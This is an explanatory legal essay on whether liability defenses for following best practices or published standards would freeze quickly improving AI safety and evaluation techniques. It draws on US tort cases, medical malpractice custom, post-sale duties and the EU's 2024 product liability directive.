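# Does a Best-Practice Liability Defense Freeze Safety Techniques That Are Still Improving Quickly?

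## What is a best-practice liability defense, and why might it freeze safety work?

A best-practice liability defense is any rule that reduces or removes a firm's liability, its legal duty to pay for harm, because the firm followed accepted practice, a published standard or a regulation. Lawyers call it a compliance defense when it rests on obeying a statute, regulation or named standard, and a state-of-the-art defense when it rests on the product having been as safe as knowledge or technology allowed at the relevant time. Either defense lets a firm know beforehand that its precautions will count as enough, which ordinary liability law mostly does not. A firm with that assurance may stop improving its precautions. This does little harm if the best available precaution stays the same for twenty years, but if it changes every few months, the firm soon falls well behind.

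Safety techniques for artificial intelligence change that fast. An alignment method is a technique for making an AI model behave as its developer intends, such as extra training that rewards a model for refusing to help with a cyberattack. An evaluation method tests what a model can do or tends to do, which helps developers judge whether it is safe to release. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) counts alignment work among the tasks for which only the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable) can take primary responsibility. Developers have a reason to want protection from liability, because Ball argues that without it, judges and juries with no particular expertise will write the first real standards case by case. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications,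 lists the interaction between best practices and liability as unsettled and notes that some commenters doubted whether AI firms should get such protection at all. Members of Congress have since made proposals that could increase developers' liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a House draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to place a duty of care on AI firms while overriding state AI laws.

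### Negligence and product liability

A tort is an act or omission that harms a person or property and for which the law provides a remedy, usually money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), American tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case.

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. A driver who kills someone while looking at a phone has probably been negligent. The plaintiff, the party who sues, must prove that the driver owed a duty of care, that the driver breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury in a reasonably direct and foreseeable way. Best-practice defenses mostly address breach. The firm argues that it was not careless because it did what the standard required. A version of this already applies to doctors, who owe their patients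 the standard of care that prevails in the medical community, so the profession's usual practices help define the duty.

Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes, and in principle the plaintiff does not have to show that anyone was careless. In *Defensive Use of State of the Art Evidence in Strict Products Liability*, Spradley (1983) separates three kinds of defect, which an electric kettle can illustrate. If one kettle leaves the factory with a cracked handle, it has a manufacturing defect. If every kettle in the line has a lid that falls off during pouring, the line has a design defect. If the kettle works as intended but the leaflet does not mention that the vent stays scalding after the switch clicks off, it has a warning defect.

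Design-defect cases matter most for safety techniques because the plaintiff usually points to something safer the maker could have done. *Danger Is My Business* (Ausness, 2014) recounts that a few decisions seemed to demand products as safe as current technology permits, but most courts came to prefer an economic standard. Under that standard, a maker must keep spending on safety as long as the next dollar saves more than a dollar in accident costs, and a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk. Ordinary liability therefore does not require every feasible improvement. A best-practice defense can discourage only the improvements that ordinary liability would have encouraged, so any estimate of freezing has to count only those.

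The law has not settled whether an AI model is a "product." *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the limited case law mostly does not treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one. Negligence applies to AI developers either way, since everyone owes a general duty of care.

### How strong the protection is

In the weakest form of the defense, compliance is only evidence. The firm tells the jury that it ran the tests the standard required, the plaintiff replies that a better test existed, and the jury decides. American law usually treats regulatory compliance this way. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe compliance as typically necessary, but not sufficient, to avoid liability.

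A rebuttable presumption is an assumption in the firm's favor, such as that it took reasonable care, which the injured party can overturn with evidence. It helps the firm less than it sounds, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. But it also requires the jury to treat compliance with best practice as reasonable care unless the plaintiff produces proof that it fell short, and in a technical field such proof requires expensive experts.

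FindLaw's legal dictionary defines an affirmative defense as one that gives a reason, other than a denial of the allegations, why the defendant is not liable. The defendant bears the burden of proving it. The firm therefore has more to prove than under a presumption, but once it has done so, the claim fails even if the plaintiff could have shown that a careful firm would have done more. Several American states have written their data-security laws this way. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure*, a law firm's guide to these laws, includes an Oklahoma statute, in force since January 2026, that lets a firm raise its compliance as an affirmative defense if it used "reasonable safeguards" and gave proper notice of a breach. Other states limit class actions or damages instead.

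People often call any of these a safe harbor. A safe harbor is a statute that states in advance which conduct earns protection from liability; another law firm's glossary, Winston & Strawn's *What Is a Safe Harbor?*, defines it similarly. The term doesn't specify how strong the protection is, so a safe harbor can contain a presumption, an affirmative defense or full immunity. Writers on AI also use the term in a different sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it to mean reduced penalties for firms that find their own violations through audits, disclose them promptly and fix them. That version rewards firms for being candid about failures, and a firm could qualify without having met any standard beforehand.

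Preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, is stronger than all of these. Because tort law is mostly state law, preemption can end a lawsuit before any jury compares one technique with another. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, divide it into express preemption, where the federal text itself displaces state law, and implied preemption, which courts infer from the structure and purpose of a federal scheme. Courts infer it when federal regulation fills a whole field, when a firm could not obey both sets of rules, or when state law would obstruct a federal goal, including the goal of capping regulation. Ausness observes that if state law demands the economically best level of safety and federal law accepts less, preemption makes the lower level prevail. In an extreme case, federal law barred generic drug makers from strengthening a warning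 label on their own, and the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue them over the weak label.

### What the firm has to match

The strength of a defense determines what a firm gains by qualifying, but how it qualifies depends on the benchmark used. The terms for these benchmarks are ambiguous. Spradley found at least six meanings of "state of the art" in court opinions and commentary, including industry custom, government standards, hazards that nobody could have known about, and designs that were technically possible but too costly. Four benchmarks cover most of what matters for the question of freezing.

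A dated standard is one that the law cites in a fixed edition, so later editions don't change what the law requires. A current-version clause ties the defense to the latest edition, usually with a grace period for catching up. AI companies' voluntary commitments also allow for later standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that they name the risk-management framework of the US standards institute NIST "or future standards". A customary-practice test compares a firm's conduct with what most of its industry does. A technological-advancement test compares it with the safest feasible technology, whether or not anyone else used it.

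Suppose a standard published in January names a test for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and a developer runs that test on every model. In June researchers publish a better test. In December a criminal injures someone with help from one of the developer's models, which passed the January test but would have failed the June one. Under a dated standard, the developer is protected from liability and would still be protected five years later. Under a current-version clause, it is protected until the standards body adopts the June test and the grace period ends. Under a customary-practice test, it is protected until most of its rivals switch, and each of them can wait for the others. Under a technological-advancement test, it may have lost its protection in June.

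The table combines the two classifications. Its ratings are inferred from incentives and depend on whether a plaintiff could still win by pointing to the June test.

| Strength of protection | Dated standard | Current version | Customary practice | Most advanced feasible technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the jury | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
| Rebuttable presumption | Medium | Low | Medium | Very low |
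| Affirmative defense | High | Medium | Medium to high | Low |
| Preemption | Very high | Medium to high | Rarely arises | Low |

In the bottom row, custom rarely preempts anything because preemption comes from federal law, not from an industry's habits. A federal rule could, however, require the safest feasible technology, and Ausness notes that some federal statutes set safety levels that way. The "medium" ratings under the current-version clause depend almost entirely on how often someone revises the standard.

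Courts that accept evidence about the state of the art must also choose the date at which to assess it, and Spradley records disagreement over whether that should be the date of manufacture, injury or trial. The choice may make no difference for a stamping press, but it may matter for an AI model that went on sale in March. A technological-advancement test applied only as of March would excuse the developer for ignoring the June test altogether.

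### Two rival predictions

One hypothesis is that protection from liability removes a reason to improve. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss conditional liability shields, which make a company immune if it adheres to certain regulations or standards. They argue that such shields will tend to weaken the incentive to go beyond the requirements, and could "ossify" safety practices while the understanding of AI safety is still young. A better evaluation takes staff and computing time, but without a shield it also lowers the damages the firm can expect to pay. A complete shield removes that benefit, while the evaluation still takes the same resources. Firms have other reasons to improve, such as customers who dislike models that misbehave, so the hypothesis predicts that improvement will slow but not necessarily stop.

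The opposing hypothesis is that protection draws laggards up to a standard and keeps them meeting it as it rises. Ball's proposal states this view well. Government would license private bodies to write safety and security standards for AI developers. A developer that opted in and met the standards would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models. The private body would audit the developer every year and could withdraw the protection, which would also lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would therefore have to keep requalifying for immunity under requirements that can change between audits. Ball wants several such bodies to compete, with few rules about how they work, to leave room for new testing methods.

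The slowness of ordinary liability gives this hypothesis some support. Van der Merwe and colleagues, though cautious about liability shields, concede that years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment, that most viable claims settle before they can create any precedent, and that fear of liability may discourage firms from investigating or documenting the risks of their own models. A possible verdict in the 2030s gives a developer little reason to adopt a test that came out last month. Some developers also seem to lag behind existing guidance. *Catastrophic Liability* says that many frontier developers do not appear to follow one of the practices in NIST's guidance.

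The two predictions largely concern different firms, so they conflict less than they seem to. The defense gives developers below the standard a reason to meet it, but removes one reason for those already at or above it to keep improving. The overall effect therefore depends on how many firms are below the standard and whether the standard changes. In frontier AI, the effect on the leading firms may be the greater concern. Ball himself expects the practices of these few firms to become the benchmark for everyone else. If he is right, a slowdown among them would also hold back the benchmark.

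Firms may also meet the standard only on paper. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which firms adopt documents and review processes that satisfy a regulator but don't change their actual practices. It cites legal scholarship on courts that accept such procedures as evidence of diligence. A defense that judges firms by their procedures would encourage symbolic compliance.

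### What exactly could freeze

"Safety work" covers three activities, and a defense can affect each in its own way.

Adoption, meaning the use of existing techniques, has frozen if a better test is public and cheap in June but developers protected by the defense keep running the January test. A clause requiring them to follow the current version of the best practices addresses this fairly well, but only after each revision.

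A current-version clause does little to encourage firms to invent new techniques, since a firm gets the same protection whether or not it contributes any. The technological-advancement test is the hardest of the four on slow adopters, but even it may discourage developers from looking for safer methods, because a developer that invents one makes it feasible and so raises the standard a court will hold it to.

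The current-version clause is only as useful as the process for revising the standard. Protected firms have a reason to resist revisions, because each one obliges them to spend money to keep an immunity they already have. Ball doubts that traditional government standard-setting can move fast enough for AI, but he also warns that developers may flock to the most lenient private body. As a remedy, he proposes that if government revokes a body's license, every developer under it loses protection at once. Many developers have already written their own standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites published safety frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and G42, among others. If a defense rested on one of these documents, the firm it protected would control the revisions and could quickly tighten or weaken the text.

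## Does following industry practice or a published standard protect a firm in court today?

In most American courts, following industry practice or a published standard counts as evidence in a firm's favor, but a jury can still find the firm liable. Any new defense for AI developers would replace this rule, so the defense's effect on safety work depends partly on how much outdated practice courts already tolerate.

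### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale caught them the next day off Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow sank after its crew escaped. The cargo owners and the barge owner sued, and the case reached a federal appeals court as *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932).

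A weather bureau at Arlington broadcast two forecasts a day. Four other tows took shelter at the Breakwater after their masters received the morning forecast or something like it. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have put in if he had heard such a report. Both tugs had radio receivers, but neither worked. The sets belonged to the masters, and the tug owner had neither supplied nor supervised them.

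Only one towing line equipped its tugs with radio receivers. Judge Learned Hand still held the tug owner liable, because a suitable set cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and warned of dangers that a crew could not otherwise discover. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." Common practice is usually prudent, but the courts decide what the law requires.

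That famous sentence goes further than the case needed. Some tugs had receivers and some did not, so Hand saw no real custom, and he found it easy to say that the owners who had them were right. A plaintiff who can name one careful competitor therefore has a much easier case than one who must argue that an entire industry was careless. Hand also dismissed a federal statute on ships' radios as irrelevant, because it required transmitters for calling for help and the tugs had needed receivers to get the news.

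### The exception for doctors

For most of the twentieth century, courts treated customary medical practice as the binding standard for doctors. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury judges whether a precaution was worth taking. *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law* (Peters, 2002) explains that under the medical rule, the jury decides only whether the doctor did what the profession does. Courts justified this rule on the grounds that jurors cannot evaluate medicine and that doctors put their patients ahead of profit.

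Many courts have since changed their position. By 2002, Peters counted eleven states and the District of Columbia that expressly refused to equate reasonable care with customary care, and nine more states that had adopted a "reasonable physician" test without discussing custom. The most famous refusal is *Helling v. Carey*, decided in Washington State in 1974. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. But the court held that it could set the standard itself and find the doctors negligent, according to a summary in *Estate of Fleming v. Nicholson* (1998), a Vermont case.

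*Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) puts the total at nearly half the states. It adds that many of the others ignore the old rule in practice, because trial judges let experts testify about "acceptable" care without asking what most doctors do. The count is rough. Peters's 2002 list includes Wisconsin, but the 2024 article cites a 2017 Wisconsin case in which customary care did not have to be "scientifically tested or proven effective". Peters also supports a draft restatement, an influential type of legal summary, from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The draft defines reasonable care as what a provider's peers regard as competent and treats custom as relevant but not binding.

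Medicine offers some evidence on whether protecting those who follow custom freezes practice. University physicians have often told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" and use discredited methods than to depart from them. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict glucose control reduces the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. Nearly half of physicians do not follow clinical practice guidelines.

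The statistics show that medicine changes slowly, but not that the legal rule is the reason. Peters does not compare states that kept the rule with states that dropped it, and some doctors simply don't know the guidelines. The physicians' remarks are anecdotes, but they bear more directly on the legal incentive. They also reveal a problem beyond complacency, which is that a binding customary-practice test exposes a doctor who adopts a better method early to liability, since departing from custom is what the plaintiff has to prove.

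### Safety regulations and published standards

Section 4 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* is the usual reference on how regulations affect product liability. Under that section, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the jury may take that into account but may still find the product defective.

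If a regulation requires a kettle's lid to stay shut when the kettle tips to 45 degrees, a lid that falls off at 30 degrees makes the kettle defective with respect to scalding. A lid that holds at 45 degrees but falls off at 50 satisfies the regulation, but an injured customer can still argue that a better latch would have cost ten cents. Similarly, in negligence law, breaking a safety statute can by itself establish carelessness, a doctrine called negligence per se, but obeying the statute does not establish care.

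*A Regulatory Compliance Defense for Data Breach Actions*, a post on the law journal blog Notice & Comment, gives four reasons why courts give compliance so little weight. Industries influence the rules that govern them, so the rules tend to set a minimum. Legislatures and agencies are slow to update the rules. Some safety statutes carry criminal penalties, so lawmakers forbid only the worst conduct. And nobody can write a rule in advance that fits every situation. The first two reasons are also the main reasons to expect a compliance defense to freeze safety work. Courts have in effect already responded to the problem of outdated standards by declining to treat compliance as conclusive.

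Some judges would allow a stronger defense. Notice & Comment describes an influential 1978 opinion in an aircraft case by Hans Linde, a justice of the Oregon Supreme Court. Linde would have accepted compliance as a defense if the government had supervised the testing of a design and specifically approved it as safe. The plaintiff could defeat the defense by showing that the agency's standards were less demanding than product liability law, or that the agency had not examined the part in dispute. Most voluntary standards would not qualify, because no government body tests the product.

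The common law protects some firms for following instructions. Ausness describes the contract specification defense, under which a manufacturer that builds to a buyer's design is not liable for flaws in the design unless the danger is obvious. In a Nebraska case, a worker caught his arm in the exposed chain of a machine built to his employer's specifications, which included no guard, and the court applied the defense in the manufacturer's favor. The defense does not help a developer that designs its own models, because it rests on the idea that a firm should not be liable for a design it did not choose.

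### Pennsylvania keeps the evidence out

Pennsylvania gives compliance even less weight. Michael Sullivan fell through a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed. Two spring-loaded pins held the platform in place, and Sullivan argued that a user could accidentally rotate them out of position. The maker, Werner, wanted to tell the jury that the scaffold met federal workplace-safety rules and the voluntary standards of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The trial judge excluded that evidence, and when the jurors asked to inspect a sample scaffold, defense counsel had to cover its certification stickers. The jury awarded $2.5 million.

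In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, the lead opinion of Pennsylvania's supreme court (Mundy, 2023) upheld the exclusion of evidence that the manufacturer had complied with industry standards. Under the state's version of strict liability, a seller is liable for a defective product even if it took "all possible care". The lower appeals court had reasoned that compliance shows only how careful the manufacturer was, which is irrelevant if the product is unsafe.

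The ruling is less firm than it looks. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*, a law firm's commentary, notes that only three justices joined the lead opinion and a fourth agreed only with the result. Todd (2023) dissented in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*. The exclusion also covers only strict liability claims over a product's design. Sullivan had also brought a negligence claim, under which Werner's care would have mattered, but withdrew it at trial. Plaintiffs in Pennsylvania can therefore keep evidence of a firm's compliance from the jury by pursuing only strict liability design claims.

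The fourth justice's opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* is more relevant to whether standards freeze safety techniques. Donohue (2023) complained that Werner had never put the ANSI standard itself in the record, so no court could tell what its drafters had considered. To show why this matters, she discussed a federal case about ANSI's standard for metal ladders. A trade association of ladder manufacturers and suppliers had paid for that standard. Manufacturers and other industry members could hold no more than a third of the seats on the committee that wrote it, but each manufacturer judged its own compliance. According to its text, the standard was based on current designs and materials. The federal court concluded that the committee had not meant its rule on rung width to disqualify a type of ladder that some committee members already sold.

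A standard written this way records what the industry is doing at the time. If complying with it were a complete defense, it would protect the manufacturers from liability for continuing to sell the ladders they already made.

### What a survey of 107 cases found

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examines how courts treat standards across many kinds of technology. Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", read the results, and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way. They conclude that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and that noncompliance is rarely sufficient by itself.

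Hurwitz and Lu base this conclusion on a reading of cases that they sorted by type, without counting who won, and they warn that the sample is not comprehensive. Reported decisions often concern what evidence a jury may hear, so they cannot show how often juries side with firms that complied. Working from Hurwitz and Lu's outlines and case summaries, ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the two parts that present the survey and apply it to AI. Hurwitz revised the draft, but a footnote still combines a Pennsylvania case and a New York case into one that doesn't exist. Even so, the main finding is credible because it agrees with the Restatement and with the individual decisions that the paper describes. In one, a Washington State court rejected the idea that regulations set the standard of care.

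According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts give compliance substantial weight mostly when the plaintiff has no concrete alternative to offer, or no other evidence that the product was unreasonably dangerous. Plaintiffs overcome it by showing that the standard was too lax or did not address the risk that injured them. Compliance therefore protects a firm less as better techniques appear, which is close to how a rule designed to keep techniques from freezing would work.

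In practice the protection may be stronger than this, because a plaintiff has to get evidence of the better technique admitted. Judges screen expert witnesses for reliability, and they often treat the use of published standards as a sign that an expert's method is sound. One judge criticized an expert for not consulting an ANSI test for "foot slip". Other judges have admitted experts who cited no standard and have let the jury decide how much to believe them. If a plaintiff's case depends on an evaluation method that researchers published last month and no standards body has adopted, the judge could exclude the expert, and the plaintiff could then lose the case.

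Jurors may also give standards more weight than the law does. Hurwitz and Lu report that judges worry that official-looking standards will mislead juries into treating compliance as decisive. The jury in *Sullivan* had heard no evidence about compliance, yet it asked whether the federal workplace-safety agency inspects every product on the market.

Compliance has its clearest effect on punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant that consciously disregarded a danger. Hurwitz and Lu find that courts generally refuse them when the defendant complied with applicable standards. In a 2015 case, a federal judge in Georgia threw out a claim for punitive damages before trial because the forklift met both ANSI and federal workplace standards. American law thus already has a partial best-practice defense, under which a compliant firm still pays for the harm but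 usually avoids punitive damages. This defense probably does little to freeze safety techniques, since compensation alone can be very expensive, and a firm that knowingly ignored a better safeguard would have trouble denying conscious disregard. Some courts have counted a failure to adopt known safety guidance as support for punitive damages.

### Statutes that give compliance more force

Legislatures can change these rules, though few have. Michigan has a rebuttable presumption that a manufacturer is not liable if its product complied with relevant standards from a responsible federal agency. In a 2004 case that Hurwitz and Lu discuss, the presumption depended partly on the federal workplace-safety agency's adoption of standards from Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organization. A private standard can therefore help protect a manufacturer from liability once an agency endorses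 it. Utah has a similar presumption, and Texas has one for vehicles that meet federal safety standards.

Michigan formerly went much further for prescription drugs. Under a 1995 statute, approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a conclusive presumption that the manufacturer was not liable. Unless a listed exception applied, a patient could not win even by proving that a more careful company would have done better. For patients, the effect was close to that of federal preemption, which has blocked many lawsuits over medical devices.

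A manufacturer protected by such a statute has little reason under that state's law to act on what it learns after approval. But drug companies sell the same drugs across the country, so an improvement could still reduce their liability in other states. Immunity in Michigan alone could therefore weaken the incentive to make improvements, but not remove it. The same would be true of an AI model released nationwide, unless many states or Congress adopted the same defense.

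### How courts may treat AI standards

Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards as evidence, not as safe harbors, at least in the near term. In older industries, standards usually followed years of accidents, and courts found them persuasive because they reflected what the industry had learned. AI standards have arrived before most of that experience. A court has less reason to defer to a two-year-old custom, particularly if the technology has changed since. Courts are also unlikely to give AI engineers the deference they have traditionally given doctors, because AI engineers are not a licensed, self-regulating profession.

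The prediction is plausible but uncertain. Hurwitz and Lu concede that courts may be tempted to accept a well-known framework, such as NIST's, as good enough, because they would otherwise have to ask jurors an open-ended question about a technology they don't understand. If courts did this routinely, a best-practice defense could develop without legislation.

Much also depends on what an AI standard requires. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard to which firms can be certified, sets out how an organization should run its AI risk program but does not require any particular alignment or evaluation method. A developer with excellent records could therefore stay certified for years while using obsolete tests.

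Hurwitz and Lu illustrate the likely arguments with the litigation over Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI companions. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed key claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit over a minor's relationship with one of these companions. If a company in such a case argued that it had followed a recognized framework, the plaintiff could reply that the company's governance process ignored the foreseeable risk that a young user would come to talk about self-harm. The court would then weigh compliance with the framework as one fact among many. No court has ruled on these arguments, because the parties settled on undisclosed terms, according to reports in January 2026. Hurwitz and Lu think early settlements like this will delay precedents on AI standards but also push companies to change their practices.

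### How much freezing the present law permits

The developer in the earlier example keeps running a January test for jailbreaks after researchers publish a better one in June. Current law sets no date by which it must switch. If someone is harmed in July, the developer can argue that the new test was unproven. If the harm comes in December, after a competitor has been running the new test at low cost for months, the developer is in roughly the position of the tug owner. Because the developer can't know in advance when a jury would say it should have switched, it has a reason to switch early.

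Liability has spread a new technique quickly before, even among doctors. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated X-rays in 1895. As Hurwitz and Lu recount, American courts were admitting X-ray images as evidence by 1897, and surgeons were soon advised to obtain them in difficult cases, if only for their own protection. The parallel with AI is imperfect because a surgeon wanted an image that could show a jury the treatment was sound, whereas a more sensitive evaluation may leave a developer with a record of dangers that it failed to fix.

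Current law thus gives firms almost no right to stop improving their safety techniques, but firms that stop often avoid liability. A plaintiff must identify a better technique, persuade the judge to admit expert testimony and refuse any settlement before a court rules that the old technique was inadequate. Rulings can also take years. The tug owner lost its appeal more than four years after the storm. Firms also take a risk when they promise more than the law requires, because departing from their own safety practices can be evidence of negligence if it increases the danger. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to keep a company's published policies modest.

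A new defense that let juries consider compliance as evidence would therefore change very little outside Pennsylvania. But a conclusive defense for complying with a standard as it stood on a specific date would change a great deal, because the developer would no longer have to wonder whether a jury would expect the June test.

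## Does a firm's duty end when the product ships, or must it keep updating?

Whether a best-practice defense rewards a firm for no longer improving its product depends partly on the date the court uses to judge that product. A court that looks only at the day of sale ignores whatever researchers learn afterward. If the court also considers later knowledge, the firm can lose the case because of a new discovery, so it has a reason to look for new discoveries.

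The law can also leave the date of judgment alone and add a post-sale duty to warn about, monitor, update or repair a product. American courts have mostly relied on duties to warn. The European Union has changed the date of judgment for software that its maker can still update.

### What the maker knew or should have known

New Jersey briefly adopted the harshest rule. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville*, asbestos manufacturers argued that nobody could have discovered the danger when they made their products. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest, *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Prods. Corp* (1982), the state supreme court reasoned that blame is irrelevant in strict liability, so it treated the manufacturers as having known of the hazard "regardless of the state of scientific knowledge" at the time. The court did not decide whether the hazard had been undiscoverable, because the only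 issue before it was whether the manufacturers could raise that defense.

One of the court's reasons bears directly on whether the defense freezes safety techniques. The manufacturers had treated scientific knowledge as outside their control. The court replied that an industry's own spending on safety research partly determines what is known, so the defense could reward an industry for not looking for dangers. The argument fits AI well, since the leading developers do much of the research on their own models' failures. Its weakness is that nobody can warn of a danger that no amount of research would have revealed, so for such dangers the rule works as compulsory insurance.

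The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from *Beshada* two years later, in *Feldman v Lederle* (1984). An antibiotic that Carol Ann Feldman took as a small child had discolored her teeth. The manufacturer, Lederle, said it had not known of this side effect when it distributed its warning literature. A jury found for the company, and a lower appeals court twice upheld the verdict, the second time after reconsidering it in light of *Beshada*. The supreme court held that a manufacturer's duty to warn depends on what it knew or should have known when it distributed the drug. But it ordered a new trial because evidence suggested that Lederle had learned of the danger while Feldman was still taking the drug. The court's *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1984), a short order, confirmed that *Beshada* still applied to all pending asbestos cases.

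*Feldman* is still fairly demanding. The manufacturer must prove that the information was not reasonably available, and what it learns later can oblige it to notify users. The court also held manufacturers to the standard of an expert in their field, which a federal appeals court had explained in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case. Under that standard, a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its own products, and the law presumes it knows what an expert would have learned by doing so.

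Under the expert standard, an AI developer could not excuse itself by saying its staff had missed a published method of jailbreaking its model. But the standard only determines what the developer should have known by a certain date. If that date is the day of release, the developer has to read everything published before then, and research published a week later affects only its next model.

### American duties after the sale

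Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have warned. For this duty to apply, the seller must know, or have reason to know, that the product poses a substantial risk. It must also be able to identify the people who need the warning and reasonably assume that they are unaware of the danger. Those people must be able to receive the warning and act on it, and the risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning them. The duty applies whether or not the product was defective when the firm sold it.

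Under the section's official comments, constant monitoring of products in use is too burdensome to require of most sellers. The exception is makers of prescription drugs and medical devices, whom courts have traditionally required to keep testing and monitoring their products. An ordinary manufacturer can therefore satisfy American law by responding sensibly to the reports it receives.

Courts have been much more reluctant to require retrofits, which are improvements to products already sold. In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich* (1993), a case about a farm cultivator, the Kansas Supreme Court accepted a post-sale duty to warn but refused to impose a duty to recall or retrofit, because it thought legislatures and agencies were better placed to do so. Michigan's supreme court similarly refused to require repair or recall in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), a case about an industrial press.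 Section 11 of the Restatement imposes liability over recalls only when the government has ordered one or the seller has begun one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly.

This reluctance protects manufacturers whose products met the standards of their day but later fell behind. In a field where techniques change within months, that would describe almost every product. Manufacturers are still liable for products that were already defective at sale.

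One reason for the reluctance is that finding every owner of a thirty-year-old press is expensive, and some owners will refuse to stop work for a repair. Another is that a duty to retrofit could discourage invention, since each safer design would oblige the inventor to rebuild all its old machines. Cost is a much weaker objection for software, because a developer can update it remotely, as carmakers already do for some recalls. But a duty to rework all the old models after every improvement to a new one could still discourage invention.

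### Germany's duty to monitor

German courts expect more vigilance. They have derived a duty to monitor products after sale from the general rule on negligence in section 823 of the Civil Code. The manufacturer must collect and evaluate complaints and also search for information in sources such as scientific journals and accident reports. In 1986, the Federal Court of Justice extended the duty to other companies' accessories, after a Honda motorcycle with a fairing from another company became unstable and its rider died.

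Depending on the danger, the manufacturer may only have to issue a warning, or it may have to change its production or recall the product. In 2008 the same court held that a manufacturer of nursing-care beds did not have to pay for refitting them, because a warning could adequately protect the patients. German law makes it harder for a firm to remain ignorant of its products' dangers, but it does not entitle every customer to a free upgrade.

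It is unclear how this duty will fit with the EU's new rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) calls it unsettled whether plaintiffs can still invoke Germany's fault-based liability alongside them. The EU text preserves national liability based on grounds other than a product's defectiveness, which suggests that a claim for careless monitoring should survive.

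### The EU changes the date

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its 1985 product liability rules. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (Article 2), while the old rules still cover earlier products (Article 21).

Article 4 of the directive defines "product" to include software, whereas in America it remains unsettled whether software is a product. Under a recital, an explanatory passage in the directive's preamble, developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). The German law that implements the directive covers cloud services and AI systems, regardless of how they are delivered, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

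Article 4 also defines the "manufacturer's control", on which most of the other changes depend. A manufacturer has control if it supplies or authorizes updates, or is merely able to supply them. A developer therefore cannot give up control by deciding not to send updates.

Under Article 7, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning. They ordinarily consider when the product reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control afterward, when that control ended. A developer that still runs its model still has control, so that later date has not yet arrived.

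Under Article 11, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. If a kettle was sound when it left the shop and its handle later cracked in a house fire, the manufacturer is not responsible. But a manufacturer that controls its software loses this defense if the defect comes from the software, an update, or "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety".

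Another defense, the development risk defense, is a state-of-the-art defense that covers defects nobody could have discovered given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. In a 1997 case on the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that this knowledge includes the most advanced research, whatever the industry's habits, as long as the research was accessible. An adviser to the court suggested that a European manufacturer might not be able to reach a Manchurian researcher's findings published only in a local Chinese-language journal. A paper posted online in English would be much harder to overlook.

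The new wording refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period" of the manufacturer's control. A developer might argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of the articles on control and fits poorly with Article 7, but no court has ruled on it. If courts reject it, the defense will fail if researchers could have discovered the danger while the developer could still send an update. The defense also does not depend on whether a remedy existed. If everyone knew of a danger but nobody knew how to fix it, the developer would have to argue that the product still met reasonable expectations.

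Under Article 7, a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one, or a better update, exists, so a developer doesn't have to adopt every improvement. This rule is hard to reconcile with liability for failing to supply updates that were necessary "to maintain safety". The word "maintain" suggests preserving a level of safety, not raising it. But an unchanged model becomes less safe as attackers learn new jailbreaks, so preserving its original level of safety may require new safeguards.

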